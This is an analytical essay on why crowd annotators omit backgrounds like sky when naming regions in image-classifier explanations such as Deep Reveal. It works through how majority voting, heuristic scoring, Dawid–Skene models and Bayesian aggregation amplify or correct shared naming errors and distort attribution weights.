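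Stuff covered 69.1% of the pixels and made up 69.4% of the separate regions, but only 38.2% of the nouns referred to it. Relative to the area they cover, things got about 3.6 times as many mentions as stuff. Caesar and colleagues, who had set out to show that stuff matters, emphasise that it still accounted for more than a third of the nouns, which is a lot for something that one might dismiss as irrelevant background.

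The figures fit the church example only loosely. Caesar and colleagues count "building" as stuff, along with "street", "field" and "beach", so a church would probably count as stuff too, like the sky. Many of these words also describe where a scene takes place, which people have more reason to mention than the sky. The 38.2% may therefore be too high as a guide to how often people mention sky, for which Caesar and colleagues give no separate figure.

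One of their examples suggests that each part of the scenery is also named less often because caption writers choose different parts to mention. All five captions of a railway picture mention the train, but only two mention the track, two the station and two a bridge.

People can name scenery when the task requires it. Annotators of the same pictures had to assign a class to every area, and only 6% of the pixels had none. But they chose from a prepared list, and the program had already filled in the objects. The captions may leave out sky because the writers were looking at something else or because nobody asked about it, and this comparison cannot show which.

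Berg et al. (2012), in *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, tried to predict which parts of a picture people will mention, using what people describe as a stand-in for what they find important. They examined composition (such as size and position), the category of the object or scene, and how usual it is for an object to have a certain property or appear in a certain scene. Sky over a church is usual, like yellow on a banana, which would be a reason not to mention it.

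Spain and Perona, in *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*, found that simple measurements of a region roughly predict the priority people assign to an object, even without information about what the picture means. So people may choose what to report partly because of how it looks in the picture, rather than what they learn from it about the scene.

### What people write when the question is about the region

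*Deep Reveal* asks players what helped them guess. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) instead asked Mechanical Turk workers to describe what they saw. It collected about 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three workers describing each neuron. In a convolutional network, a neuron here means a single filter with its feature map. For each neuron, workers saw the 15 pictures with the strongest response, with the regions of highest activity highlighted. The instructions told them to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" in one sentence and warned that the regions might show several different things, but did not ask for a class.

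The three descriptions of a neuron were often different. The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which is higher when the words of two texts are closer in meaning. Average agreement between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. A low score does not necessarily mean that someone was wrong. For one neuron, the workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". "Brown snakes" names an object that the worker recognised, while "long, thin objects" describes a shape that all the regions may share. If the neuron responds to the shape, "brown snakes" is too narrow, just as "soccer field" is for grass.

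The researchers used the descriptions to train MILAN, a program that describes new neurons. On four networks kept out of its training, MILAN's agreement with the human descriptions was between 0.31 and 0.38. This is higher than the agreement between people, but it does not mean that MILAN describes neurons better than people do. MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words, against about 4.5 for the human ones, and use about 1,000 different words, against 4,600. A short, general phrase may resemble several human descriptions more than they resemble each other. The researchers call these scores a sanity check and warn that the human descriptions may be noisy.

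A program that learns from human descriptions could also learn what people leave out. MILAN gives each candidate description $d$ of a set of highlighted regions $E$ the score

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first probability is how likely a person is to describe these regions with $d$, and the second is how likely a person is to use $d$ for any neuron at all. Subtracting the second lowers the scores of phrases that people use for everything. It can also partly correct for things people leave out. Suppose people write "sky" a fifth as often as they should, whatever else the picture shows. Both probabilities for "sky" are then a fifth of what they should be, and the two errors would cancel if $\lambda$ were 1. MILAN uses $\lambda = 0.2$, so the score corresponds to the ratio $p(d \mid E) / p(d)^{0.2}$, which for "sky" is $0.2^{0.8}$, or 28%, of what it would be without the omission.

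Even $\lambda = 1$ would not help much if people left out the sky mainly when it was next to a steeple. Then $p(d \mid E)$ would fall a lot for regions beside steeples, while $p(d)$, an average over all neurons, would hardly change. MILAN also applies the score only to 50 candidates that $p(d \mid E)$ already favours, so a word that people seldom write may never be scored.

The researchers did not test whether MILAN leaves out scenery, and their examples are mixed. For one neuron, the human description was "the crowd" and MILAN's was "Athletes". The researchers describe this as mistaking the context for the highlighted regions. The same mistake may have happened with the sky in the church picture, but here the person correctly named the background and MILAN did not. For another neuron, the human description was "green animals and plants" and MILAN's was "Grass". People do sometimes name backgrounds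 when asked about the region, and a program trained on their answers can too.

### Omission in vision-language models

Many newer systems learn from far larger collections of captions, but more data does not remove the habits of the people who wrote them. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched the training captions of three models that combine pictures and text for information about position, number, time and what is absent. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of pictures from the web, give the position of one thing relative to another. On tests of these four topics, open-source models scored 54 points below people on average. Kamath and colleagues extrapolated from models of different sizes and concluded that CLIP would need an impractical amount of data or parameters to catch up with people.

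Kamath and colleagues explain the gaps with the conversational maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. Someone who posts a picture of a match writes "at the game today!" and does not say how many spectators there were. What the listener needs depends on the question the speaker is answering, even if it is unspoken, so changing the question changes what people report. For the same COCO pictures, the instructions for two newer sets of captions drew out two to three times as many statements about number and position as COCO's own instructions did. This suggests that the wording of the MILAN task would elicit more mentions of the sky than that of *Deep Reveal*, although Kamath and colleagues did not study scenery.

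Their work also suggests that models should have less trouble with scenery than with counting. In text, "yellow banana" is rarer than "green banana", yet models can still recognise yellow bananas because they learn the colour from other yellow things. "Before" is harder to learn this way, because scenes before a game and before an exam look nothing alike. Sky is more like a colour, since it is directly visible and looks much the same in many pictures. A model could learn to recognise sky from the captions that mention it, but might still leave it out when describing a church, because it also learns from captions what people consider worth saying.

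Position in the picture, rather than captions, may explain some omissions. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* that CLIP and related models focus on the centre of a picture and miss important objects near the edges. Sky is often at the top edge, so a system that uses CLIP to choose names could miss it for that reason alone.

The same family of models nevertheless uses backgrounds to predict classes. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on frames from videos altered to show a person performing one action against the background of another. CLIP predicted the person's action 4.3% of the time and the background's action 15.1% of the time. When the background came from weather forecast videos, it predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89.1% of the time. The effect was strong for backgrounds distinctive of one action and weak for those that occur with many.

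*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that, averaged over pictures of all kinds, those with sky in the background most often led CLIP to predict "vulture" and "airship". A classifier may therefore depend on the sky in pictures where people see no reason to mention it. These results concern CLIP and a similar model. The VGG-16 that Bianchi and colleagues explained may have learned different associations from its ten classes.

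### Three reasons to leave out the sky

An annotator may leave out the sky because an object attracts more attention, because the sky does not help to identify the class, or because the region is too diffuse to name. Knowing the class, which the last section discussed, can add to any of these effects, but each can occur without it.

If objects draw attention more than backgrounds do, that would explain why people name a steeple whose tip is barely inside the region. The findings of Spain and Perona make this plausible, as does the tendency of caption writers to skip small objects. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because sky often covers more of a picture than anything else, and "sky" would then be among the most common names. A better explanation would have to include edges, contrast or position, all of which a mask changes. The mask removes most of the church, but it can leave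 the tip of the steeple as the only detail in an otherwise plain patch.

Bianchi and colleagues prefer the second explanation, that people mention what is diagnostic. It has good support outside their study. Misra and colleagues point to psychological research in which people leave out an object's typical properties unless they need those properties to distinguish it from something else. The question in *Deep Reveal* strengthens this tendency.

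Diffuse regions are hard to name because they have no outline or parts, and because several words often fit. Caesar and colleagues give the example of a grassy field, which one annotator calls "grass" and another "field". They prepared a fixed list of classes to avoid such inconsistencies, but annotators who worked on the same picture still agreed on only 73.6% of it on average. This explanation is weak for a clear blue sky, because everyone knows the word, but more convincing for haze, a blurred lawn, or a patch whose only feature is a gradual change from light to dark.

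The remedy depends on why people leave out the background. If the steeple draws their attention, covering it should lead them to name the sky. If they report only what is diagnostic, asking about the region should work better. If they lack a word for what they see, a list of words should help, though *Deep Reveal* deliberately offers none.

### A test with parachutes

Bianchi and colleagues give each cluster map several names because a map may cover a combination of features. In their example, a map highlights a person and the sky, which together lead the network to predict "parachute", though neither would alone. The sky is therefore a good clue for this class, but they consider it less useful in church pictures. Comparing the two classes would provide a test, but they did not carry it out.

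Diagnostic value and the object's pull on attention can be compared using regions of parachute and church images that are clearly mostly sky, with a small part of an object at the edge. If only diagnostic value matters, players should name the sky more often for parachutes than for churches. If only the object's pull matters, they should miss the sky equally often in both classes. If both matter, players should name the sky more often for parachutes than for churches, but still less often than they name the person or the parachute.

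An equal result would not prove that the object is responsible, because a region that is hard to name would be equally hard to name in both classes. Adding patches that show only sky would help distinguish these explanations. People should name the sky in these patches if an object had been drawing their attention, but still not name it if they did not know what to call it.

The comparison is only fair if the objects are equally noticeable. A bright parachute may attract more attention than a grey steeple, and a distant parachutist may attract less. The regions therefore need to match in the share of sky and in the size and contrast of the object. They also need to be clear, because players who expect sky may see it in an ambiguous patch, and would then name it more often for parachutes even if its diagnostic value had no effect.

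How useful sky is as a clue also depends on the alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten equally likely classes, and that sky appears in 80% of the highlighted regions of parachute pictures, 50% of those of church pictures and 10% of those of each of the other eight classes. Seeing sky then raises the probability of "parachute" from 10% to 38%, but it also raises that of "church" from 10% to 24%. For a player whose list includes "church" but not "parachute", sky is strong evidence for a church.

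The random class lists in *Deep Reveal* allow a stricter version of the test. Some players would see a church region with "parachute" on the list, and others would see the same region without it. Because the picture is the same, the steeple should draw attention equally in both groups. If players report what is diagnostic, those without "parachute" on their list should write "sky" more often. If only how strongly the object draws attention or the difficulty of naming matters, the list should make no difference.

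There are probably too few existing answers to settle the question. Divided evenly, the 1,954 cluster maps would give each class about 195 maps and 1,000 answers. If 30 of the maps in each class are mostly sky, those maps have about 150 answers. If players name the sky about 30% of the time, a difference of less than 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The true margin is wider because the answers come from only five pictures per class, and all the maps of one church show the same steeple. A new experiment would therefore gain more from pictures of other churches and parachutes than from additional players.

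## What voting and scoring do to errors that annotators share

Projects that collect names from volunteers usually ask several people about each region and keep the most common answer, because most of them are unlikely to make the same careless mistake. This reasoning holds for random errors, which are wrong names that vary from annotator to annotator. If three of five annotators call a patch of sky "curtain", "wall" and "water", "sky" still wins with two votes. The reasoning fails for shared errors, which are wrong names that many annotators give for the same reason, such as guessing the class or habitually leaving out backgrounds.

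### How more answers strengthen a wrong name

Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of writing "steeple" for a region that is mostly sky, and otherwise writes "sky". For an odd number of annotators $n$, the chance that the majority writes "steeple" is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{\,n-k}$$

With five annotators, the chance that exactly three write "steeple" is 31%, that four do is 36% and that all five do is 17%, so the chance of a majority for "steeple" is 84%. With 25 annotators it is about 98%. Asking more people would help if "steeple" were the right name, because voting favours the more common name whether it is right or wrong.

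The calculation assumes that the annotators are independent, meaning that none of them influences another. They can still have the same reasons for what they write, because people who have never met can all see the same tip of a steeple and answer the same question about it.

A wrong name can also win without a majority. If 40% of annotators wrongly write "steeple", 30% write "sky" and the rest write many different things, "steeple" will be the most common name about 99% of the time with 400 annotators.

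An average over all regions can hide this drop in accuracy. Suppose that four in five regions are easy, so that each annotator has an 80% chance of naming any one of them correctly, and that the rest are like the sky region above. A single annotator names about 70% of all regions correctly. A majority vote of five gets about 79%, and a majority vote of 25 gets about 80%. Overall accuracy rises because accuracy on the easy regions approaches 100%, while accuracy on the sky regions falls from 30% to 16% and then to 2%.

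The count also depends on which answers a program treats as the same. Bianchi and colleagues convert the answers into lists of numbers with Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives similar lists to phrases with similar meanings. Their program then groups similar answers under a single word. In the church explanation, it kept "cross" apart from "crucifix" and "tower" apart from "steeple". A background can also lose votes when different descriptions of it are counted separately. If five players write "sky", "clouds", "blue background", "steeple" and "steeple", three have described the background, but "steeple" wins by two votes to one unless the program groups the first three answers.

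### The scoring rule in *Deep Reveal*

Bianchi and colleagues do not simply take the most common name. They score each name by its frequency, minus 0.1 for each hint taken by the players who gave it. A hint is one step of uncovering more of the picture. If all the players who gave the name guessed the class wrongly, the name keeps only a quarter of its score:

$$s = c\,(f - 0.1\,h)$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the name, $h$ is the total number of hints, and $c$ is 1/4 if nobody who gave the name guessed correctly and 1 otherwise. They justify the 1/4 by saying that players who guess wrongly are more likely to be imprecise.

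Suppose three players see the sky region, wrongly guess "parachute" without taking a hint, and write "sky". Two others take one hint each, guess "church" and write "steeple". If frequency means the number of players, "sky" scores 3 / 4 = 0.75 and "steeple" scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. "Sky" would win a plain vote, but "steeple" wins under this rule. At least eight players would have to write "sky" after a wrong guess for it to beat 1.8, and maps received only five answers on average.

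The paper does not specify whether frequency is a count or a share of the answers. With shares, "steeple" still leads, 0.20 to 0.15. But if the two players had taken two hints each, the share for "steeple" would drop to zero and "sky" would lead. With counts, "steeple" would still lead, 1.6 to 0.75.

The discount makes sense if a wrong guess indicates that the player misread the region. Someone who mistakes a church for a gas pump may well call the door a price display. The discount makes less sense for a region that is mostly sky, because sky is poor evidence for a church. A player who correctly guesses "church" has probably noticed something else in the region and is likely to name it.

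Suppose half the players notice the tip of the steeple and write "steeple", and 90% of them guess "church". The other half notice only sky and write "sky", and 20% of them guess "church" by luck. The two names are equally common among all players, but 82% of those who guessed correctly wrote "steeple". The players who guessed correctly are therefore mostly those who looked at the less typical part of the region.

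Because the rule applies the discount only when all the players who wrote a name guessed wrongly, a single player also has a lot of influence. If one of the three who wrote "sky" had happened to guess "church", the discount would not apply, and the score for "sky" would rise from 0.75 to 3. With the chances just given, all three guess wrongly about half the time. In a vote of three to two for "sky", the winning name would then depend on whether at least one of the three made a lucky guess.

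The deduction for hints is small. A player who takes all five hints before guessing correctly still adds 0.5 to a name's score, twice as much as a player who takes none and guesses wrongly. Bianchi and colleagues describe the score as heuristic and don't compare its results with those of a plain count or with names they know to be correct.

Before grouping the answers, the program also sorts them by guessed class and removes the name of that class from each one. This prevents Sentence-BERT from treating "ear of the dog" and "dog paws" as similar just because both contain "dog". But if a player guessed "church", the word "steeple" remains, even though the guess may have influenced it just as much. After the removal, an analyst who finds only "roof" in the data can't tell whether the player wrote "roof" or "church roof".

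The guessed class also guides the translation of Italian answers. *Cielo* can mean "sky" or "heaven", and the program might choose "heaven" when the guessed class is "church". Bianchi and colleagues report no such case, but if it happened, every player who guessed "church" and wrote *cielo* for the sky could have their correct answer translated into the same wrong name.

For pictures that the network misclassifies, Bianchi and colleagues suggest using only the names given by players who made the same mistake. If the network took the church for a parachute, this would remove "steeple" and keep "sky", which could well be an improvement. But the remaining players would all have the same mistaken idea of the picture, and if they all took the wires on the roof for the cords of a parachute, no other answers would be left to contradict theirs.

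### What agreement between annotators shows

In an early study of how far people agree on such names, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (*Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, 2018) asked five annotators to name what a network responded to in pictures of 12 bird species. The researchers first attached a small network that reproduced the classifier's score for each species from five components instead of 4,096. For each picture, they then kept the smallest set of components that made up at least 90% of the evidence in favour of the species. This produced 1,502 highlighted regions in 691 pictures.

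The annotators saw all the regions for one species together, each shown as a coloured map over the whole picture. They sorted the regions into groups that made sense to them and named the groups. They didn't have to identify the species and could leave out any region they couldn't interpret.

For most species, each annotator left roughly 20% to 40% of the regions unnamed, and the annotators largely agreed on which ones to leave out. The most common outcome was that all five named a region, and the second most common was that none did. Together, the five named only slightly more regions than a typical annotator did alone, so more annotators would probably have named few of the regions that all five left out.

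Hamidi-Haines and colleagues measured agreement on the rest by comparing the groups of each pair of annotators. Suppose two annotators name the same 100 regions. The first calls 60 of them "eye" and 40 "wing". The second calls the same 40 "wing", but calls 50 of the other 60 "head" and 10 "eye". One-to-one matching pairs each group with at most one of the other annotator's groups, choosing the pairs that share the most regions. It pairs "wing" with "wing" and the first annotator's "eye" with the second's "head", so agreement is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. A looser matching allows one group to match several, so "eye" can match both "head" and "eye", and agreement rises to 1.

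In the study, average agreement was 0.78 with one-to-one matching and 0.91 with looser matching. As the example shows, these figures measure only whether people grouped the same regions together, so the names can still differ. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also compared the names of matched groups, counting "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. Weighted by the number of regions, only 57% of the names were equivalent with one-to-one matching, and 53% with looser matching. When they also accepted pairs in which one name was part of the other, such as "open wing" and "wing", the figures rose to about 98% and 97%. They concluded that the exact words should not be trusted, though the relations between broader and narrower names were more consistent.

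The figures also leave out the hardest regions, because they count only those that both annotators named. On average, these were 79% of the regions that at least one annotator named. If each annotator named 70% of all regions, both would have named about 62%, and an agreement of 0.78 on those would mean that they agreed on only about 48% of all regions.

Perfect agreement would show that random error was low, but the annotators could still all agree on a wrong name. All five saw the same birds and knew that birds have eyes, so they could all call a component "eye" even if it responded to any small dark spot on a light background.

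Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also compared the names with the network. For each component, they found the group in which an annotator had put the most regions, and calculated the fraction of the component's named regions that belonged there. Averages for the five annotators ranged from 0.48 to 0.58, so about half of a component's named regions fell outside its main group. The components may respond to several parts of a bird or to an unnamed pattern that these parts share, and people can agree on "eye", "wing" and "beak" in either case.

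Hamidi-Haines and colleagues found that a major reason annotators left regions unnamed was that the regions looked like noise, for example because they lay at the edge of the picture or on background with no clear meaning. The researchers consider such regions possible signs of a faulty classifier. Other unnamed regions were recognisable but too rare to form a group, a problem that a larger set of pictures might solve.

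An explanation in this study is meant to label an unnamed region "other", meaning that something there contributed to the prediction but the annotator had no name for it. In *Deep Reveal*, a region like the sky over the church may get the label "steeple" when "other" would have been more accurate.

But leaving a region unnamed is useful only if the explanation shows that it was left unnamed. One annotator's summary for the black-capped vireo gives "eye" as the only name for 88% of the pictures, which Hamidi-Haines and colleagues take to mean that the network looked only at the eye. The 51 pictures of this species had 81 highlighted regions, so in some of them the annotator either called two regions "eye" or left one unnamed. If the annotator often left regions unnamed, the network also used something that the summary doesn't show.

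In a follow-up, *User‐guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (2021), Hamidi‐Haines, Qi and colleagues extended the approach to two recognition tasks and again found significant agreement between participants. A few named groups were enough for their explanations. This makes it less likely that the agreement was peculiar to one task, but agreement on more tasks still doesn't show that the names are correct.

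The highlighted regions may also be wrong. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) looks back on the work that produced the additional network. The researchers started with explanations that covered many pictures, concluded that these are not credible without solid explanations of single pictures, and then developed more accurate heatmaps. If a heatmap highlights the wrong place, the explanation will be wrong even if five people name that place correctly.

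### Estimating how each annotator errs

More sophisticated methods than voting try to estimate what kinds of mistakes people make. The standard ones are Dawid–Skene models, named after the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. They give each annotator what can be called a naming matrix, a table of the probabilities that a region truly showing one thing is named as each possible thing. The probability that a region shows thing $k$ is then

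$$P(k \mid \text{names}) \propto p_k \prod_{j} \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,n_j}$$

Here $p_k$ is the fraction of all regions that show thing $k$, $n_j$ is the name annotator $j$ gave, and $\pi^{(j)}_{k,\,n_j}$ is the chance that this annotator gives that name to a region showing $k$.

The naming matrices are unknown at the start, so the model has to estimate them from the answers. It typically begins by provisionally treating the majority name for each region as correct and counting how often each annotator departs from it. It uses these counts to calculate new probabilities for what each region shows, uses those probabilities to update the counts, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. An annotator who often contradicts the others on apparently clear regions loses influence.

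Such a model can overrule a majority if it has the right naming matrix. Suppose half the regions show sky and half show steeples. Annotators write "steeple" for 70% of the sky regions but "sky" for only 2% of the steeple regions. A single "sky" is strong evidence that the region shows sky, because annotators rarely write it for a steeple. The middle column of the table shows the probability of sky for a model that uses these rates, and the last column shows it for a model in which the 70% rate is wrongly set to 5%.

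| Five answers | Probability of sky, with the true rate of 70% | Probability of sky, with an assumed rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 "sky", 3 "steeple" | 99% | 23% |
| 1 "sky", 4 "steeple" | 80% | under 0.1% |
| 5 "steeple" | 16% | under 0.1% |

The second model could easily arise in practice. Most sky regions in a collection may show open sky over a golf course or behind a parachute, which annotators name correctly. A model with a single set of error rates for "sky" estimates them mainly from these regions. It then applies the same rates to the sky beside a steeple, which annotators misname, and gives the wrong name a high probability.

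Giving annotators a separate naming matrix for each class they guess would help, since the error depends on the class. The model would then have to infer from the answers alone that church pictures contain two kinds of region, one that nearly everyone calls "steeple" and one that about 70% of people do. It could do this with enough answers if the rates were stable within each kind. But if all the regions were of the second kind, the answers would fit equally well whether the regions showed sky and people were wrong 70% of the time, or the regions showed steeples and people were wrong 30% of the time.

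*Deep Reveal* collected too few answers to estimate a separate matrix for each player. Even with only 20 possible names, a matrix has 400 entries, and the average player gave 47 answers. A model for these data would have to assume that players err in similar ways, or learn the error rates from regions whose content the researchers had already established. The second option would handle shared errors better, as long as those regions included sky next to steeples.

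### Bayesian aggregation with a fixed error rate

A simpler model of this type assumes that everyone makes mistakes at the same rate. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues used it in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) to check descriptions of a network's neurons. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a description and 15 pictures, and selected the pictures that contained the thing described. They did not have to think of a name or guess a class.

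Oikarinen and colleagues call the error rate $\eta$ and assume that errors occur at random. If $a$ workers say that the thing is in a picture and $b$ say that it is not, their use of Bayes' rule comes down to

$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} = \frac{P_0}{1-P_0}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{a-b}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before anyone has answered. They measured an error rate of about 13%, so each additional "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7. If 1% of pictures contain the thing, two workers who both say yes raise the probability only to 31%. A majority vote would have counted it as present. This caution is useful for rare things, where false alarms can easily outnumber correct answers.

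Oikarinen and colleagues set $P_0$ either to a fixed 1% or to an estimate from SigLIP, which, like CLIP, scores how well a text fits a picture. With SigLIP's estimates, the method needed about a fifth as many answers as other methods to reach the same accuracy. With the fixed 1%, it did about as well as a majority vote. Most of the improvement therefore came from the information SigLIP added, and little came from how the method handled human error.

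This and a better way of choosing which pictures to show reduced the estimated cost of comparing five description methods on 200 neurons from $108,000 to $720. The best of the five was Linear Explanations, which picks words from a fixed list and accounts for both weak and strong responses.

The tests provide little evidence about shared error. In one, a program reversed 13% of the correct answers at random, which rules out shared error by design. The other used real workers, nine for each of 300 pictures per neuron. It covered only five neurons, chosen because their descriptions were clear, such as "lizard". These conditions are good for measuring carelessness, but choosing neurons with clear descriptions avoids cases like sky next to a steeple.

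The revised version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), acknowledges that some pictures and descriptions are harder than others. It tries a model in which the error rate varies between pairs of picture and description, with a distribution fitted to the workers' answers. The average error rate is 23%, well above the earlier 13%. The fitted distribution implies that about one pair in eight has an error rate above 50%, so most workers would get it wrong. This figure comes from the fitted curve, not a count of such pairs, but it suggests that shared error may not be rare even in a simple yes-or-no task.

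The two models give very different results for a constant majority. The next table compares them on whether a region shows a steeple, starting from a probability of 50%.

| Answers | Probability of a steeple, with the same 13% error rate everywhere | Probability of a steeple, with error rates that vary |
|---|---|---|
| 7 yes, 3 no | 99.95% | 77% |
| 70 yes, 30 no | practically 100% | 81% |

With a fixed error rate, more answers bring the model's probability for "steeple" close to 100%, even if the region is mostly sky. With varying rates, the probability levels off at about 81%, however many people answer, because this could be one of the pairs that most people get wrong. Another 1,000 answers in the same proportion would neither confirm nor rule out that possibility. The model gives "steeple" the higher probability only because low error rates are more common than high ones.

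The model with varying error rates still did slightly worse in the researchers' tests, so they kept the simpler one. They are not sure why it did worse, but suggest that nine answers may be too few to estimate an error rate for each pair. False certainty about a few pictures may not matter much for ranking description methods, which was their purpose, but it matters more when the name goes into an explanation that somebody will read.

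SigLIP's estimate can correct an error that annotators share if SigLIP does not make the same one. Oikarinen and colleagues let this estimate go as low as 0.1%. If it starts there, two workers who both say "steeple" raise the probability to only about 4%. Seventy votes for "steeple" against thirty would outweigh any starting estimate. SigLIP also learned from pictures paired with text written by people, so it may have learned some of the same errors.

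*Beyond Top Activations* also reports workers' agreement as Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.19 and 0.27 for the two networks in the main study and 0.40 in the test with clear descriptions. Three of the researchers rated pictures from that same test and reached 0.77. They take this as a sign that better raters would improve the results, which is probably true of random error. But colleagues on the same project may also share assumptions about what a description covers, and those shared assumptions would raise kappa too.

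Neither kind of model can detect a shared error from the answers alone, unless the annotators make it less often in some situations that the model can recognise. The method of Oikarinen and colleagues can also expose a wrong name by comparing the workers' answers with how strongly the neuron responds across many pictures. If a neuron described as "steeple" also responds to open sky over a beach, workers will correctly say that those pictures contain no steeple, because nothing about a beach suggests a church, and the description will get a low score.

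## How a wrong name changes the attribution

A wrong name changes what a weight is attributed to, but not the weight itself, because the program calculates the weights before any player sees a masked picture. An explanation can therefore be wrong even if every weight in it is right.

### Merging maps with the same name

After voting and scoring give each cluster map a top name, Bianchi and colleagues merge all the maps in a layer that have the same name. The program takes a weighted average of the maps and adds up their weights. This makes sense when the maps really show the same thing, either because the clustering split it by mistake or because it appears in several parts of the picture, like the wheels of a garbage truck.

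Suppose a layer has three cluster maps for a church picture, weighted 0.5 for the steeple, 0.3 for the sky and 0.2 for the cross.

| | Steeple | Sky | Cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the maps show | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The explanation, if the top name for the sky map is "steeple" | 0.8 | none | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A reader would conclude that the steeple accounted for four fifths of the layer's weight and that the sky played no part.

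To find the error, somebody has to compare the name with the picture. Checking that the weights still add up to 1 would not reveal it. Nor would comparing heatmaps, because merging cluster maps, like merging feature maps, leaves the layer's heatmap unchanged.

Merging makes that comparison harder. Before the merge, a reader could see two maps called "steeple" and notice that one shows mostly sky. Afterwards, a single map covers both areas. The explanation lists three names per map, so "sky" might still have appeared as a second choice, but the program also averages the names' scores. Suppose "steeple" scores 4 and "sky" 1 on the sky map, while on the steeple map "steeple" scores 3 and "tower" and "cross" 1 each. If the program uses the maps' weights for this average, "steeple" gets 3.4, "tower" and "cross" get 0.63 each, and "sky" gets 0.38. "Sky" is now fourth, so the explanation no longer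 lists it.

Merges are common. In the thesis version of the experiment, De Santis and Bianchi report that merging reduced the 1,954 cluster maps to 1,192, or from about 4.3 to 2.6 per picture and layer. They grouped synonyms by hand, so the number may differ in the published version, which used Sentence-BERT. Many of these merges were probably correct, but nobody has counted how many joined maps that show different things.

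### Expected weights from a naming matrix

If the sky gets the wrong name only some of the time, a naming matrix can describe the average effect. The matrix now applies to the top name that remains after voting and scoring, not to the answers of one annotator. Suppose that sky maps end up as "steeple" 60% of the time and as "sky" 40% of the time, while steeples and crosses always get the right name. With rows for what a map shows and columns for its name, both in the order steeple, sky, cross, the matrix is

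$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $w$ is the list of true weights, the expected list of reported weights is

$$r = M^{\mathsf T} w$$

The $\mathsf T$ swaps rows and columns, so each name gets weight from every feature that might have been given that name. "Steeple" gets all of the steeple's 0.5 and 60% of the sky's 0.3, for a total of 0.68. "Sky" gets the remaining 0.12, and "cross" keeps its 0.2.

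The steeple's weight of 0.68 is an average across explanations, which would give it 0.8 in 60% of such pictures and 0.5 in the others. Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, so the total weight stays the same however many names are wrong.

An average can be correct even when some of the names are wrong. If steeple maps were named "sky" 36% of the time, a weight of 0.18 would move in each direction, and the averages would still be 0.5 and 0.3. This would be a coincidence, and an unlikely one if class knowledge causes the errors, because players who think of a church have a reason to call sky a steeple but little reason to call a steeple sky.

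The formula also assumes that heavy maps are as likely to get a wrong name as light ones. That may not be true of *Deep Reveal*, where players asked for slightly less help with heavier maps. Suppose half the sky maps have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 0.1, and "steeple" is the top name for 40% of the heavy ones and 80% of the light ones. The average error rate is still 60% and the average weight still 0.3, but the steeple gains only 0.14 instead of 0.18.

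### Working back to the true weights

Someone who knows the matrix can reverse the calculation:

$$w = (M^{\mathsf T})^{-1} r$$

In the example, only sky maps get the name "sky", and 40% of them do. Dividing the reported 0.12 by 0.4 gives the true weight of 0.3. The missing 0.18 must have gone to "steeple", and subtracting it from the 0.68 reported for "steeple" gives a true weight of 0.5.

This requires good estimates of the error rates, taken from regions like the ones in question, which a later section discusses. The matrix also needs a row for everything the maps may show. If some maps show trees and annotators call those "steeple" too, then without a row for trees, the trees' weight will stay assigned to the steeple.

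The correction is accurate on average over many pictures, but not for single pictures. If the explanation of one picture wrongly gives "steeple" 0.8 and "sky" 0, the formula leaves the error in place, because 0 divided by 0.4 is still 0. If another explanation correctly gives 0.5 and 0.3, the formula wrongly changes these to 0.05 for the steeple and 0.75 for the sky.

The correction becomes less reliable as the right name becomes rarer. If labellers call sky maps "sky" only 5% of the time, the formula multiplies the reported weight by 20. With five pictures, each with a sky map of weight 0.3, there is a 77% chance that labellers call none of the maps "sky", which makes the estimate zero. If they call exactly one "sky", the average reported weight is 0.06 and the estimate is 1.2, more than the weight of the whole layer.

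If annotators never write "sky", the correction is impossible because the rows for sky and steeple are identical and the matrix has no inverse. A reported weight of 0.8 for the steeple fits true weights for steeple and sky of 0.5 and 0.3, 0.8 and 0, or 0 and 0.8 equally well. More pictures would not show which pair is right. The report still gives the combined weight of steeple and sky as 0.8, so an accurate explanation could use a broader name, such as "steeple or the sky around it".

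### Summaries of a whole class

The program also uses names to summarise how the network recognises a class. For one layer, Bianchi and colleagues collect the top names from all pictures of the class and give each name the average weight of the cluster maps that have it as their top name. A wrong name can make the steeple look more or less important in this summary, depending on whether the program merges the maps before it averages them.

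Suppose three church pictures each have a steeple map with a weight of 0.5, and one of them also has a sky map with a weight of 0.3, mislabelled "steeple". Averaging the four maps separately gives the steeple a weight of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.45. If the program first merges maps with the same name within each picture, the picture with the sky map has a single "steeple" map of 0.8, and the average is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.6. The correct figure is 0.5, and both methods leave the sky out of the summary.

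Bianchi and colleagues do not say whether they merged maps before or after making the class summaries. They describe merging as part of building the explanation for each picture, and De Santis and Bianchi give the reduced count of 1,192 maps before discussing the class summaries. This suggests that merging came first, in which case a misnamed sky map would exaggerate the steeple's importance.

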